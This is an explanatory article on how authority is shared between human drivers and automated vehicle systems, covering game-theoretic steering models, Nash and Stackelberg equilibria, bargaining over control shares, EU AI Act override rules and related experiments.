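# Sharing decision authority between humans and automated systems: negotiation and game-theoretic models and how they compare with observed behaviour

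## What it means to divide authority between a person and a machine

Human-machine cooperation is a branch of engineering concerned with systems in which a person and an automated agent work on the same task, such as cars that help their drivers steer and robots that an operator guides from a distance. When the two disagree about what to do next, something has to determine whose choice the system carries out. Decision authority is the right to have one's choice carried out. Engineers have used game theory and negotiation theory to describe how a person and a machine might divide it.

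A simple dispute shows the problem. A driver sits in a highly automated car, which steers and brakes by itself and leaves open only the question of where to go. Four routes lead to the destination. The driver can see the traffic at the next junction. The automation, meaning the automated agent that shares the task, has data on traffic across the whole road network, but its picture of the next junction may be out of date. Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, used this split of knowledge in a driving simulator. For a separate study of how people give way, Rothfuß drew up sets of four options, because research on attention suggests that people can keep about four things in focus at once. One of those sets, applied to the routes, looks like this:

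| Route | Utility to the driver | Utility to the automation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 7 |

A utility is a number that measures how much a side values an option. If failing to agree is worth zero to both the driver and the automation, both prefer any route to no agreement, so they have a common interest in settling. If we are willing to add a person's utilities to a machine's, every route also has the same total of eight, so the choice of route affects only how much of that total each side gets.

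### Authority and ability

Rothfuß distinguishes authority, the extent of an agent's permission or right within an interaction, from ability, the extent to which the agent can solve the task. However able it is, an agent with little authority gets its way only when the agent above it has broken down or has already reached its goals. A navigation system may plan a route better than the driver and still have no right to turn the wheel. Authority depends on ability more than the reverse, because designers do not give a machine authority over things it cannot do. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) considers authority and ability together with responsibility, which concerns who answers for the result.

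In most cars, the driver has more authority than the automated system. Lane-keeping assistance, for example, applies a turning force to the steering wheel, but *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) points out that where the steering is mechanically coupled, a driver who pushes back hard enough has the final authority.

Electronic stability control gives the machine final authority. It brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid, and the driver cannot overrule it at that moment. It has this authority because a driver with one brake pedal cannot brake a single wheel. Automation can also have final authority over steering in a steer-by-wire car, where electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

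Equal authority means that neither side may overrule the other while they are settling a dispute. Rothfuß calls such cooperation "emancipated". It is rare, though some remotely operated robots come close, because the operator and the robot's automation have the same right to start a switch between manual and autonomous driving. Rothfuß notes that one such system could still switch back and forth continually, because the underlying conflict remained. Two sides with equal rights need a procedure for reaching agreement, and most of the models in this field propose one. Even a good procedure may run out of time. If a car reaches a junction before the driver and the automation agree, someone or something must have the last word, the right to decide at that point, so the two sides are equal only until that deadline.

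Authority can also shift during the task. In the H-mode, a driving concept modelled on a rider and a horse, a driver takes back more direct control by gripping the wheel tightly, as a rider does by shortening the reins. The assistance system initiates a shift only in an emergency.

### Steering and choosing

How finely one can divide authority depends on what the two sides are doing. At the control level they act continuously, for instance by steering. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula for combining their commands:

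u = λ·u_H + (1 − λ)·u_A

The person's command is u_H, the automation's is u_A, and λ ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the person does. If the driver steers 10 degrees to the left, the automation steers 4 degrees to the left and λ is 0.7, the wheels turn 8.2 degrees. Authority is then a quantity that a designer can set at any value in that range or vary with the danger. The formula fits steer-by-wire cars best because they can blend two steering angles. In a mechanically coupled car, Marcano and colleagues explain, it is only a way to interpret how much of the turning force each supplies.

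At the decision level, the two sides choose among distinct options, such as routes or manoeuvres. The formula does not work here because routes A and D cannot be averaged. A car that steered midway between left and right at a junction would leave both roads. The two sides can still share authority by settling on another route, such as B or C, by letting each side win the disputes that matter most to it, or by letting the side that holds out longer get its way.

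Systems that share authority in this second sense are much less common. Marcano and colleagues found few real examples of shared control in automated vehicles at the level of route planning, which the standard classification of driving automation excludes from the driving task. Rothfuß surveyed cooperative decision making more widely and found that in most work the human either makes the decision or has the final say when human and machine conflict.

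### The case against a fixed leader

One way to settle the four-route dispute is to put one side permanently in charge. If that side is the automation, the driver has nothing to do while it copes, grows bored or distracted, and comes to trust the system more than it deserves. When the automation meets something it cannot handle, it hands back control. The driver then has little time to act, and must first work out where the other vehicles are and what the car was about to do. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reaction times grew as the level of automation rose.

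Rothfuß's remedy is to keep the person involved in decisions even when the machine does all the steering. Experiments with cars that take manoeuvre commands from the driver, such as "turn left", provide some support for this, with Rothfuß reporting better joint performance and a lower workload. But a driver could choose directions quite well at each junction while failing to watch the road.

A fixed leader also leaves the other side's information unused. Suppose only the driver can see the delays close to the junction, which are 0, 1, 5 and 8 minutes on routes A to D, and only the automation has data on the delays further on, which are 8, 4, 1 and 0 minutes. A driver who leads using only the visible delays takes A, and automation that leads using only its own data takes D. Either route has a total delay of eight minutes, compared with five on B and six on C. But compromise is not always better.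 If the delay further along A were two minutes instead of eight, the driver's choice would be the fastest route and any concession would lose time.

If the person and the machine shared all their information and wanted the same thing, they would agree at once. Rothfuß considers such complete sharing unlikely in practice, because decisions are often complex and, in the seconds before a junction, a person cannot take in everything the automation has stored. The lead could instead go to whichever side is better placed at the moment, but that requires a reliable way of telling which side it is. A test of the driver's alertness, for example, does not reveal whether the driver has seen a lorry that the sensors missed.

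Human leadership still has advantages. It is simple to build, since the designer need not model how people give way, and it keeps liability clear. It also spares people the annoyance of arguing with a machine. A sensible comparison has to weigh that annoyance, and the time spent arguing, against any minutes saved.

### The right to override

The law limits how far a designer can move away from human leadership. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, sets the most explicit limit. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in employment and law enforcement. The people who oversee such a system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar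 procedure.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk obligations. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cars have their own approval rules, including UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) on driver control assistance systems, so Article 14 alone does not decide the case of the four routes.

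Rothfuß holds that equal authority is compatible with requiring an off switch, because the person can always end the cooperation and equality governs only what happens within it. This reasoning works for an off switch but fits less well with a right to override any single output. A driver who can reverse each choice of route is a leader, however the negotiation went beforehand, although using that right has drawbacks and is itself a strategic decision.

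Inagaki and Sheridan argue that humans must have final authority over automation in some contexts but not in all, because human capabilities have limits. Stability control seems a fair example, since a driver in a skid would gain little from being able to override its braking.

### The dispute as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Reducing the dispute to the two favourite routes, A and D, illustrates the theory's basic terms. The driver and the automation each name one route. If they name the same route, the car takes it, and if not, both get zero utility. In each cell below, the driver's utility comes first.

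| | Automation names A | Automation names D |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver names A** | 7, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver names D** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both naming A is an equilibrium because switching to D alone would reduce the automation's payoff from 1 to 0, or the driver's from 7 to 0. Both naming D is also an equilibrium, because either side would again lose by switching alone. Either side can therefore win in equilibrium, and the theory gives no reason to expect one result over the other.

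In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each naming its own favourite seven times out of eight. They agree only about 22 per cent of the time, and each side's expected utility is 7/8, less than the 1 it would get by letting the other side win.

If the driver commits first and chooses A, the automation gets a utility of 1 by also choosing A and 0 by choosing D, so it chooses A. The driver can work this out beforehand, and so chooses A and gets 7. This is a leader-follower model, in which one side commits first or has priority and the other responds. Its solution, the Stackelberg equilibrium, is the outcome when the leader chooses its best action knowing how the follower will respond. If the automation leads instead, the car takes D even though the utilities are the same, so the order of moves determines the outcome.

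The driver's reasoning relied on knowing the automation's utilities. Real drivers do not know them, and the automation has no direct access to the driver's either, a situation called incomplete information. Suppose the automation might have data on a hazard that makes route A worse than no agreement, in which case it will refuse A. If the driver believes it will accept A with probability q, then committing to A is worth 7q on average, while committing to D is worth a certain 1. Committing to A is therefore better only if q is above one seventh. The driver's choice now depends on beliefs as well as utilities. The corresponding solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can on average, given what it believes about the other.

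### Kinds of evidence

These models rest on several kinds of evidence. A mathematical derivation shows what follows from assumptions about what each side values and knows. It can prove, for instance, that under those assumptions a certain procedure always ends in agreement before the deadline. Observation is needed to find out whether real people, such as a tired driver, meet the assumptions.

Researchers therefore record what people do and adjust a model's free parameters until its output matches the recordings as closely as possible. A small error shows that the model can describe the behaviour, but not that people reason the way the model does, and a rival model with as many parameters might fit just as well. Predicting disputes that were not used in the fitting is a harder test.

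Controlled experiments can show that one design of automation works better than another for a particular group of people and task. The same people do the same task with several designs, and the experimenters compare travel time, collisions or how hard the work felt. In the driving simulator, Rothfuß compared two negotiating designs with one that always followed the driver and one that always led. Such experiments test the whole design, including the screen and the time allowed, so better results for a negotiating design only indirectly support the equations inside it.

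## Theory: leader-follower and simultaneous models of joint control

In the dispute over routes, each side made one choice and the game ended. When they share the steering, the driver and the automation can both adjust their actions many times a second throughout the drive. Differential games model this kind of interaction with an equation that describes how the players' actions change a shared state over time. Here, that state includes the car's sideways position and heading.

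### Steering as a game

Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, worked out the theory for cars with active front steering, in which a motor adds an angle to the one the driver sets at the steering wheel. The car obeys one equation of motion:

s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B_H·u_H(k) + B_A·u_A(k)

Here s(k) is the state at time step k, u_H is the driver's steering angle and u_A is the automation's. The matrix A describes how the car moves without any steering, and B_H and B_A describe how it responds to each angle. Because both angles change the same state, neither the driver nor the automation can predict where the car will go without some estimate of the other's steering.

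Each side also has a target path and a cost function, which works like a utility turned upside down, so that lower is better. In its simplest form the driver's is

J_H = Σ [q_H·(y − r_H)² + p_H·u_H²]

where y is the car's sideways position and r_H is the position the driver is aiming for. The first term grows as the car strays from the driver's path and the second as the driver steers harder. The weights q_H and p_H set how much the driver minds each. In Na and Cole's simulations the sum covers the next two seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second. The automation has a cost function of the same form with its own target path and its own weights.

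Na and Cole solve the game by first finding each side's best reply. For any steering plan the automation might follow, one plan minimises the driver's cost, and it depends linearly on the car's state, the driver's target path and the automation's plan. The automation's best reply to the driver has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives the Nash equilibrium. Each side then applies only the first steering angle of its plan and recalculates from the car's new state.

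The simple solution depends on the car responding in proportion to the steering, which stops being true when the tyres are close to losing grip. *Piecewise Affine-Based Shared Steering Torque Control Scheme for Cooperative Path-Tracking* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2018) handles this by joining several linear models together, and its leader-follower controller kept a car stable in a simulated emergency manoeuvre. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) applies the same theory to the moment when the automation hands the car back to the driver, treating the handover as a differential game in which both apply torque to the steering at once.

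### What the driver knows about the automation

Na and Cole set out four versions of the steering game, which they call paradigms. All four use the same car but differ in what each side takes into account besides its own target path and the car's motion.

| Paradigm | The automation also considers | The driver also considers |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nash | The driver's steering | The automation's steering |
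| Stackelberg, driver leading | The driver's steering | The rule by which the automation responds |
| Cooperative Pareto | The driver's steering and target path | The automation's steering and target path |

In the decentralised paradigm, the driver and the automation each steer as if alone and detect the other only through the car's position. In the Nash paradigm, each compensates for the other's steering, so both steer harder until they reach equilibrium. In the Stackelberg paradigm, the driver understands the automation well enough to predict its response to any steering angle. In the cooperative, or Pareto, paradigm, each side minimises the sum of both sides' path errors plus its own steering effort. It is named after Pareto optimality, the condition that neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

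These models require a driver to know a lot about the automation. Even the Nash solution requires each side to know the other's target path, because the other's steering depends on it. Na and Cole ask how a driver could detect the automation's target path, and suggest that forces on the steering wheel might convey it. A Stackelberg driver must also know the automation's control algorithm, which seems plausible for a test driver but much less so for someone who has just hired the car.

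In the case study, a pedestrian runs into the road in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The automation begins a lane change to the left and the driver swerves to the right. When both give equal weight to path error, they steer against each other and the car travels along the centre line under both the decentralised and Nash paradigms. The steering angles are larger under Nash because each side also counteracts the other's steering. When the driver's weight on path error is five times the automation's, the car moves towards the driver's path but remains well short of it.

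The Stackelberg model gives a less intuitive result, in which a driver who leads with the same weight as the automation ends up closer to the automation's path than to the driver's own. Na and Cole observe that a leading driver needs a larger weight than the automation to keep the car in the centre.

### A worked example

A game with a single number in place of a path shows why. Let the car's sideways position be x = u_H + u_A, the sum of the two steering actions. The driver wants the car at 1 and the automation wants it at 0, and each dislikes effort:

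- Driver's cost: J_H = (x − 1)² + u_H²
- Automation's cost: J_A = x² + u_A²

In the Nash equilibrium, each side minimises its own cost while taking the other's action as fixed. Setting the derivative of J_H with respect to u_H to zero gives u_H = 1 − x, or u_H = (1 − u_A)/2. Doing the same for the automation gives u_A = −x, or u_A = −u_H/2. Adding u_H and u_A gives x = 1 − 2x, so x = 1/3. The driver steers 2/3 one way and the automation steers 1/3 the other way.

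If the driver leads, the driver knows that the automation will reply with −u_H/2, which will put the car at u_H/2. The driver therefore minimises the cost (u_H/2 − 1)² + u_H² by choosing u_H = 0.4. The automation replies with −0.2, and the car ends up at 0.2.

If the automation leads, the driver replies with (1 − u_A)/2, which puts the car at (1 + u_A)/2. The automation therefore minimises ((1 + u_A)/2)² + u_A² by choosing u_A = −0.2. The driver replies with 0.6, and the car ends up at 0.4.

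The cooperative solution minimises J_H + J_A over both actions together. Both conditions are u = 1 − 2x, so the two sides steer equally, and x = 2 − 4x gives x = 0.4. Na and Cole's cooperative players each count only their own effort, but they reach the same answer here because neither can change the other's effort.

In the last case, each side ignores the other. The driver expects x = u_H and so steers 0.5, while the automation is already at its target and does nothing.

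| Arrangement | u_H | u_A | Position x | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nash | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Driver leads | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Automation leads | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Leading lowers the leader's own cost compared with Nash, from 0.89 to 0.80 for the driver and from 0.22 to 0.20 for the automation. Leading can never raise the leader's cost, since a leader could always commit to its Nash action. But it also moves the car towards the other side's target. A driver who leads knows that the automation will undo half of any steering, so steering hard achieves too little for the effort. By committing to steer gently, the driver ends up further from their target, but the saving in effort outweighs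 this loss.

Leading is therefore not the same as having authority over the result. In this game each side would prefer to follow, because following rather than leading lowers the driver's cost from 0.80 to 0.72 and the automation's from 0.20 to 0.08. A follower at the steering wheel can push back a little, but in the route dispute a follower could only accept the leader's route or get nothing, so each side did better by leading.

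Moving the automation's target to −1 puts the two targets on opposite sides of the starting position, as in the pedestrian case. The car then ends up at 0 in the Nash equilibrium and at −0.2 if the driver leads, which is the pattern in Na and Cole's simulation.

Whether leading helps, however, depends on the cost functions. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) designed a similar game between a person and a machine in which leading lowers the person's cost and moves the outcome closer to the person's ideal. Their cost functions imply that the person's cost falls from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.080 when the person leads, while the machine's cost stays at 0.02.

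### Where the authority lies

If leadership does so little for the driver, something else in these models must decide whose path the car follows. Most of it is in the weights. With a weight q_H on the driver's position error and q_A on the automation's, the Nash position in the worked example is

x = q_H / (1 + q_H + q_A)

Raising q_H from 1 to 5 moves the car from 0.33 to 0.71, a much larger change than any swap of roles produces. q_H depends on the driver, but the designer chooses q_A and can let it vary during the drive.

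The designer also chooses the automation's target. If the automation adopts the driver's target of 1, the Nash position rises to 0.67 and the driver's cost falls from 0.89 to 0.22, even though neither side leads. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes a lane-changing design as making the driver the leader, with the automation following the driver's intended path to reduce steering effort. In that design, the driver gets the lane change because the automation shares the driver's target. Moving first would have achieved little against an automation with a different target.

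### Committing to a rule

The leader in the worked example commits to an action. Committing instead to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does is far more powerful. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose the automation commits to u_A = −u_H, cancelling every movement the driver makes. The car then stays at 0 whatever the driver does, so the driver saves effort by not steering. The automation has nothing to cancel, and its cost function equals zero. The driver could likewise commit to the rule u_H = 2 − 2u_A. If the automation did nothing, the driver would steer the car to 2, past the driver's own target of 1. The automation's best response is to steer 1, which brings the car to that target with no effort from the driver.

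Either rule gives complete authority to the side that commits to it, if the other side believes the commitment. The driver's rule is hard to believe because following it when the automation does nothing would give the driver a cost of 5, compared with 0.5 for steering to 0.5. A program can be held to its rule more easily than a person can.

Chasnov and colleagues showed that a machine can find such a rule by trial and error. Twenty people moved a cursor to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height represented their cost, and they could not see the machine's actions. The machine tried two slightly different rules in successive trials, compared its own costs and adjusted the rule. After ten rounds, people's actions had shifted to the machine's ideal outcome, although each person was still responding sensibly to the bar. The machine did not need to estimate the person's cost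 function.

Another of their experiments is relevant to who leads when nobody has assigned the roles. People settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine held its Nash action, and near the equilibrium in which the human leads when the machine responded to them almost immediately. A fast machine is therefore a natural follower, because it has already responded to a person's last move by the time they consider the next one.

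### A follower who makes mistakes

A designer may still prefer the automation to lead, because it can plan further ahead than a person can. To lead well, it has to predict what the driver will do, and drivers do not always choose the best available action. Zhao and Zhu (2024) developed a leader-follower model for this problem in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*.

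Their driver follows a quantal response model, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain. If action i is worth V_i to the driver, counting its later consequences, the driver picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(β·V_i) / Σ exp(β·V_j)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the driver chooses well. At zero the driver picks at random, and as β grows the driver comes close to always picking the best action. Zhao and Zhu set it to 10. With two actions whose values differ by 0.1, such a driver takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If the difference is 1, the driver takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices.

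The automation leads by announcing a strategy, which may be partly random. For each strategy it considers, it calculates the probabilities of the driver's responses and averages the results, working backwards from the end of its planning period. This puts one optimisation inside another, which the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies as a general source of complexity in Stackelberg planning. To reduce the driver's workload, Zhao and Zhu assume that the driver decides at only two of every five time steps and the automation acts alone at the rest.

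The automation can observe only the driver's actions, so its learning step uses the formula in reverse to find the values that make those actions most probable. The driver's inconsistency helps, because how often the driver takes the better of two actions, say 73 per cent of the time, shows how much better it is by the driver's values. If the driver always took the better action, the automation could learn only which one was better.

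Learning a model of each driver from scratch would take too long, so Zhao and Zhu use meta-learning. The automation first trains on data from several types of driver to find a model that it can adjust to any of them with little further data, and then adjusts it to the person at the wheel. In their simulation, five types of driver had to get past obstacles on a three-lane road and stop at a given place. All five succeeded with the adjusted model. For comparison, Zhao and Zhu tested one cautious type alone and with the unadjusted model, and that driver failed in both cases.

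Once the automation has learned a driver's values, it uses them as its objective. The automation, which is the leader in Zhao and Zhu's game, therefore has no separate aim to impose, and the game is about coordinating with an unreliable partner. The driver can still lose authority in practice. Zhao and Zhu point out that if the driver takes every action the automation recommends, the automation alone controls the car. They exclude this case by assuming that drivers make their own decisions.

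The evidence for the model is limited because the simulated drivers chose their actions using the same formula that the automation used to predict them. The value of β also depends on the scale of the utilities, since multiplying all the utilities by ten and dividing β by ten would leave every choice unchanged. The model's value of β comes from experiments on other games, so it may not suit driving.

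A more serious concern is that the formula makes costly errors extremely rare, yet a driver who has not seen a lorry may make a very costly one with complete confidence. Zhao and Zhu did test one forced error, in which the driver turned left instead of accelerating. The automation recovered and the car arrived one step late.

### Unknown costs, unknown targets and imperfect replies

All these solutions depend on what each side knows about the other. In the worked example, an automation trying to learn the driver's cost function from steering observes the driver steering 2/3 while the car is at 1/3. A driver with a target of 1 and a weight of 1 on position error would steer this way, but so would a driver with a target of 2/3 and a weight of 2. If the automation stopped steering, the first driver would take the car to 0.50 and the second to 0.44. The automation has to observe the driver's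 response at several positions before it can distinguish a strong preference for a near target from a weak preference for a distant one.

*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which engineers design the automation's cost function to suit the person's, but the person's may change once the automation is there. Varga proposes a loop that runs during the task. It estimates how strongly each side is responding to errors, infers cost functions that would make those responses a Nash equilibrium, and then redesigns the automation. The inference is reliable only to the extent that the person is in fact playing the equilibrium.

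Estimating a person's cost function also takes time. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimated people's cost functions as they made wrist movements together, and for a typical participant the estimate settled after about 20 seconds. That is quick enough for a long session of physical assistance, but a driver swerving around a pedestrian will have finished well before then. The automation would need an estimate from earlier driving, when the driver may have been behaving quite differently.

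The need to know the other side's target may be easier to relax. *Limited Information Shared Control* (2022) presents a controller that does not need every system state and trajectory, and reports that in simulation and on a test bench it behaved similarly to a controller with full information. It uses games that are close to ones in which both sides in effect minimise the same function. This describes two sides with roughly the same goal reasonably well, but is less suited to a driver and an automation swerving in opposite directions.

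Whether followers give their best reply is partly an empirical question. Chasnov and colleagues found that people did so quite closely, but those people could see their cost on a screen at every moment, which drivers cannot. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) start from the observation that people often begin with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and adapt to it only partially. Their robot can choose between showing the person what it can do and making the best use of what the person already believes. A leader that assumed a perfect reply from the start would have no reason to show the person its capabilities.

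Some evidence also supports treating physical interaction as a contest. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs play movement games modelled on the prisoner's dilemma and on pulling a rope. The pairs mostly reached Nash outcomes, while individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, reached cooperative ones. This suggests that the cooperative paradigm requires a unity of purpose that two separate controllers may not have, though this needs to be tested with drivers.

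### Why tracking a path does not choose one

The pedestrian case still goes wrong even if all these assumptions hold and both sides know everything about each other. With equal weights, Na and Cole's car travels down the centre line, and under the cooperative paradigm it does so without either side steering. If the pedestrian is still there, this is the worst available path. Yeravdekar (2020), in *Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, obtained the same result for a steering wheel that both sides hold. The driver wanted to pass three metres to one side of an obstacle, and the automation was set to pass three metres to the other. When both held the wheel equally stiffly, the car followed the average of the two paths, which is a straight line towards the obstacle.

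The equations are working correctly in both cases, but each cost function measures only the distance from one target path and does not include the obstacle. Because that distance is squared, a position halfway between the two targets counts as a fair compromise. Na and Cole take both target paths as given, so each side has already chosen left or right before their game begins, and the game determines only how hard each side pulls toward its own path. Wang and colleagues similarly note that driver models commonly assume the driver's desired path is known exactly, although many of a driver's decisions are choices among discrete actions, such as whether to change lanes.

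Adding the obstacle to the costs removes the collision but creates a different problem, because the game can then have more than one Nash equilibrium. In the version of the worked example with targets at 1 and −1, both sides can be given a large extra cost, say 10, if the car comes closer than 0.5 to an obstacle at 0. In one equilibrium, the driver steers 1.2 and the automation steers −0.7, so the car passes at 0.5, on the driver's side. The automation's cost is 2.74 and would rise to 3.14 if it moved the car to its own side. The driver's cost is 1.69 and would rise to 2.29 if the driver let the car pass on the automation's side. Neither gains by changing alone. The mirror image, with the car at −0.5, is also an equilibrium for the same reasons.

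As in the route dispute, a leader could settle this by committing first, so leadership does bring authority at this level. Zhao and Zhu's automation chooses among lanes in this way, but it uses the driver's values, so there is no conflict between their values to resolve.

*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) adds a discrete choice to the steering game in another way. At each moment a player can take over control or leave it where it is, and the equilibrium determines when control changes hands. The method allows the person's and the machine's utilities to differ somewhat. In the paper's example, however, the vehicle follows a set trajectory, so the game determines who drives along it but not how a driver and an automation with equal authority would agree on where to go.

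## Theory: bargaining over the share of control, and rules that shift it

In the steering games, the car's position depended mostly on the weights in the two cost functions, and the designer chose the automation's weight in advance. Other models instead calculate λ, the driver's share in the formula that blends the two steering commands. An engineer can work out the share that the driver and the automation would agree on if they bargained, or write a rule that changes λ during the drive.

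### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way, but only if both consent. He measured each side's gain in utility relative to the outcome without an agreement, and set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available agreement may be better for both sides. If the two sides' positions are symmetric, both gain equally, which reflects equal bargaining skill. If they would choose a particular agreement, they must still choose it when other options are removed. Because utility has no natural unit, multiplying all of one side's gains by the same positive number must not change which agreement is chosen.

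Only one agreement meets all these conditions. It is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(U_H − d_H) · (U_A − d_A)

Here U_H and U_A are the two sides' utilities from the agreement, and d_H and d_A are their fallbacks, meaning what they get without one.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product greater than 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two sides. If every point in the square were available, the bargainers would choose a gain of 1 each. Removing the unavailable points takes away only options they had not chosen, so their choice stays the same.

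In the route dispute, where failing to agree is worth zero to both sides, the product is 7 for routes A and D and 15 for B and C. A coin toss between B and C gives each side an average utility of 4, which raises the product to 16. Nash allowed such lotteries and needed them to make the answer unique. A driver may find it odd to toss a coin at a junction, but sharing control avoids this problem because a steer-by-wire car can carry out any share between 0 and 1.

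### How the fallback sets the share

Suppose the driver and the automation bargain over a, the driver's share of control. The driver would like full control and has a loss of (1 − a)². The automation has a loss of a², which is smallest when the driver has no control. If they fail to agree, each has a loss of 1. Agreement therefore gains the driver 1 − (1 − a)² and the automation 1 − a². The product of these gains is largest at a = 0.50.

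Now suppose the automation loses only 0.5 if the two fail to agree. The car might stop at the roadside, for example, which makes the driver late but affects the automation less. The automation's gain from an agreement falls to 0.5 − a². Setting the derivative of the new product to zero gives 4a³ − 6a² − a + 1 = 0, and the driver's share drops to about 0.37.

| Driver's fallback cost | Automation's fallback cost | Driver's share a | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
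|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The side with less to lose if bargaining breaks down gets more control. Minimising the total cost, as the cooperative players did in the steering game, would give 0.50 in every row, because that total does not include the fallbacks.

Unlike the driver's fallback, which depends on the driver's circumstances, the automation's is a number set in its program. A designer who lowers that number from 1 to 0.25 cuts the driver's share of control by nearly half without changing how the automation steers. The driver would not be able to tell why the car had become less responsive.

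An advantage of bargaining over adding up costs is that it needs no common unit for a person's costs and a machine's. If the designer doubled all the automation's costs, including its fallback cost, the bargaining share would stay at 0.50, but the share that minimises the total cost would fall to one third.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also has a unique solution, in which each side gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained. With fallback costs of 1 for the driver and 0.5 for the automation, this solution gives the driver a share of 0.39 instead of 0.37, so in this example the fallback matters much more than the choice of axioms.

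Nash assumed highly rational bargainers who fully know each other's preferences, an assumption as demanding as any in the steering games. He also limited the theory to cases in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent. Two controllers in one moving car do not fit that condition well, since either may be able to move the car before they have agreed.

### Bargaining in a steer-by-wire car

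Dai, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *A Bargaining Game-Based Human-Machine Shared Driving Control Authority Allocation Strategy*, used the Nash bargaining solution to allocate control authority in a steer-by-wire car. They divided authority between two path-tracking controllers they had built, one to represent the driver and one to act as the automatic steering. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Weight Collaborative Driving Strategy Based on Stackelberg Game Theory*, describe the method as finding the driving weights that maximise a utility function for the whole system.

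The bargaining is only over the weights, so the automatic steering need not solve a game against the driver at every step. Dai and colleagues consider this decoupling an advantage over earlier designs, which also had to obtain the driver's target path. They tested the method in simulation and on a bench with a driver in the loop, and report that both the driver and the automatic steering benefited. They suggest that drivers might therefore accept and trust the system more.

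In such a system, a computer works out the bargain for both sides without the driver taking part. It uses a formula for what the driver is assumed to want, so the result can only be as fair to the driver as that formula. Neither side needs the final say, because the calculation always produces an agreement.

### Risk and conflict as triggers

Other designs use a rule to adjust the weights. *Adaptive Allocation of Steering Control Weights for Intelligent Vehicles* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rule with a leader-follower steering game in which the driver leads. The driver and the automation both replan their steering at every time step, as in Na and Cole's game. The automation's weight, β, corresponds to 1 − λ in the blending formula.

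Three measurements move β during the drive:

- **Risk** comes from a map of the surroundings in which vehicles, obstacles and lane edges each add a value that rises as the car approaches them.
- **Conflict** comes from the difference between the two steering angles. An S-shaped curve converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so that momentary slips count for little.
- **Driver state** is a score that is lower for a tired or distracted driver.

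A fuzzy controller, which applies if-then rules to overlapping grades such as "low" and "high", turns these measurements into a change of weight. It gives the automation more authority when risk is high and lets the driver keep more when risk is low and the two steer very differently. The driver leads the game throughout, but here too the weights affect authority more than the order of moves does.

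In simulation, the automation's weight stayed below 0.2 for a driver in good condition. A driver in worse condition, who nearly hit the road boundary when steering alone, received more help and followed a smoother path. Jiang and colleagues then had three people change lanes at 20 metres per second on a steer-by-wire test bench. Shared control reduced their overshoot, the distance by which the car went past the centre of the new lane, by 98.75, 85.54 and 98.58 per cent. The first driver's overshoot fell from 42 centimetres to half a centimetre, and the second's from about 4 centimetres to half a centimetre. The third driver had overshot by only 0.7 millimetres without shared control, so that percentage has no practical meaning.

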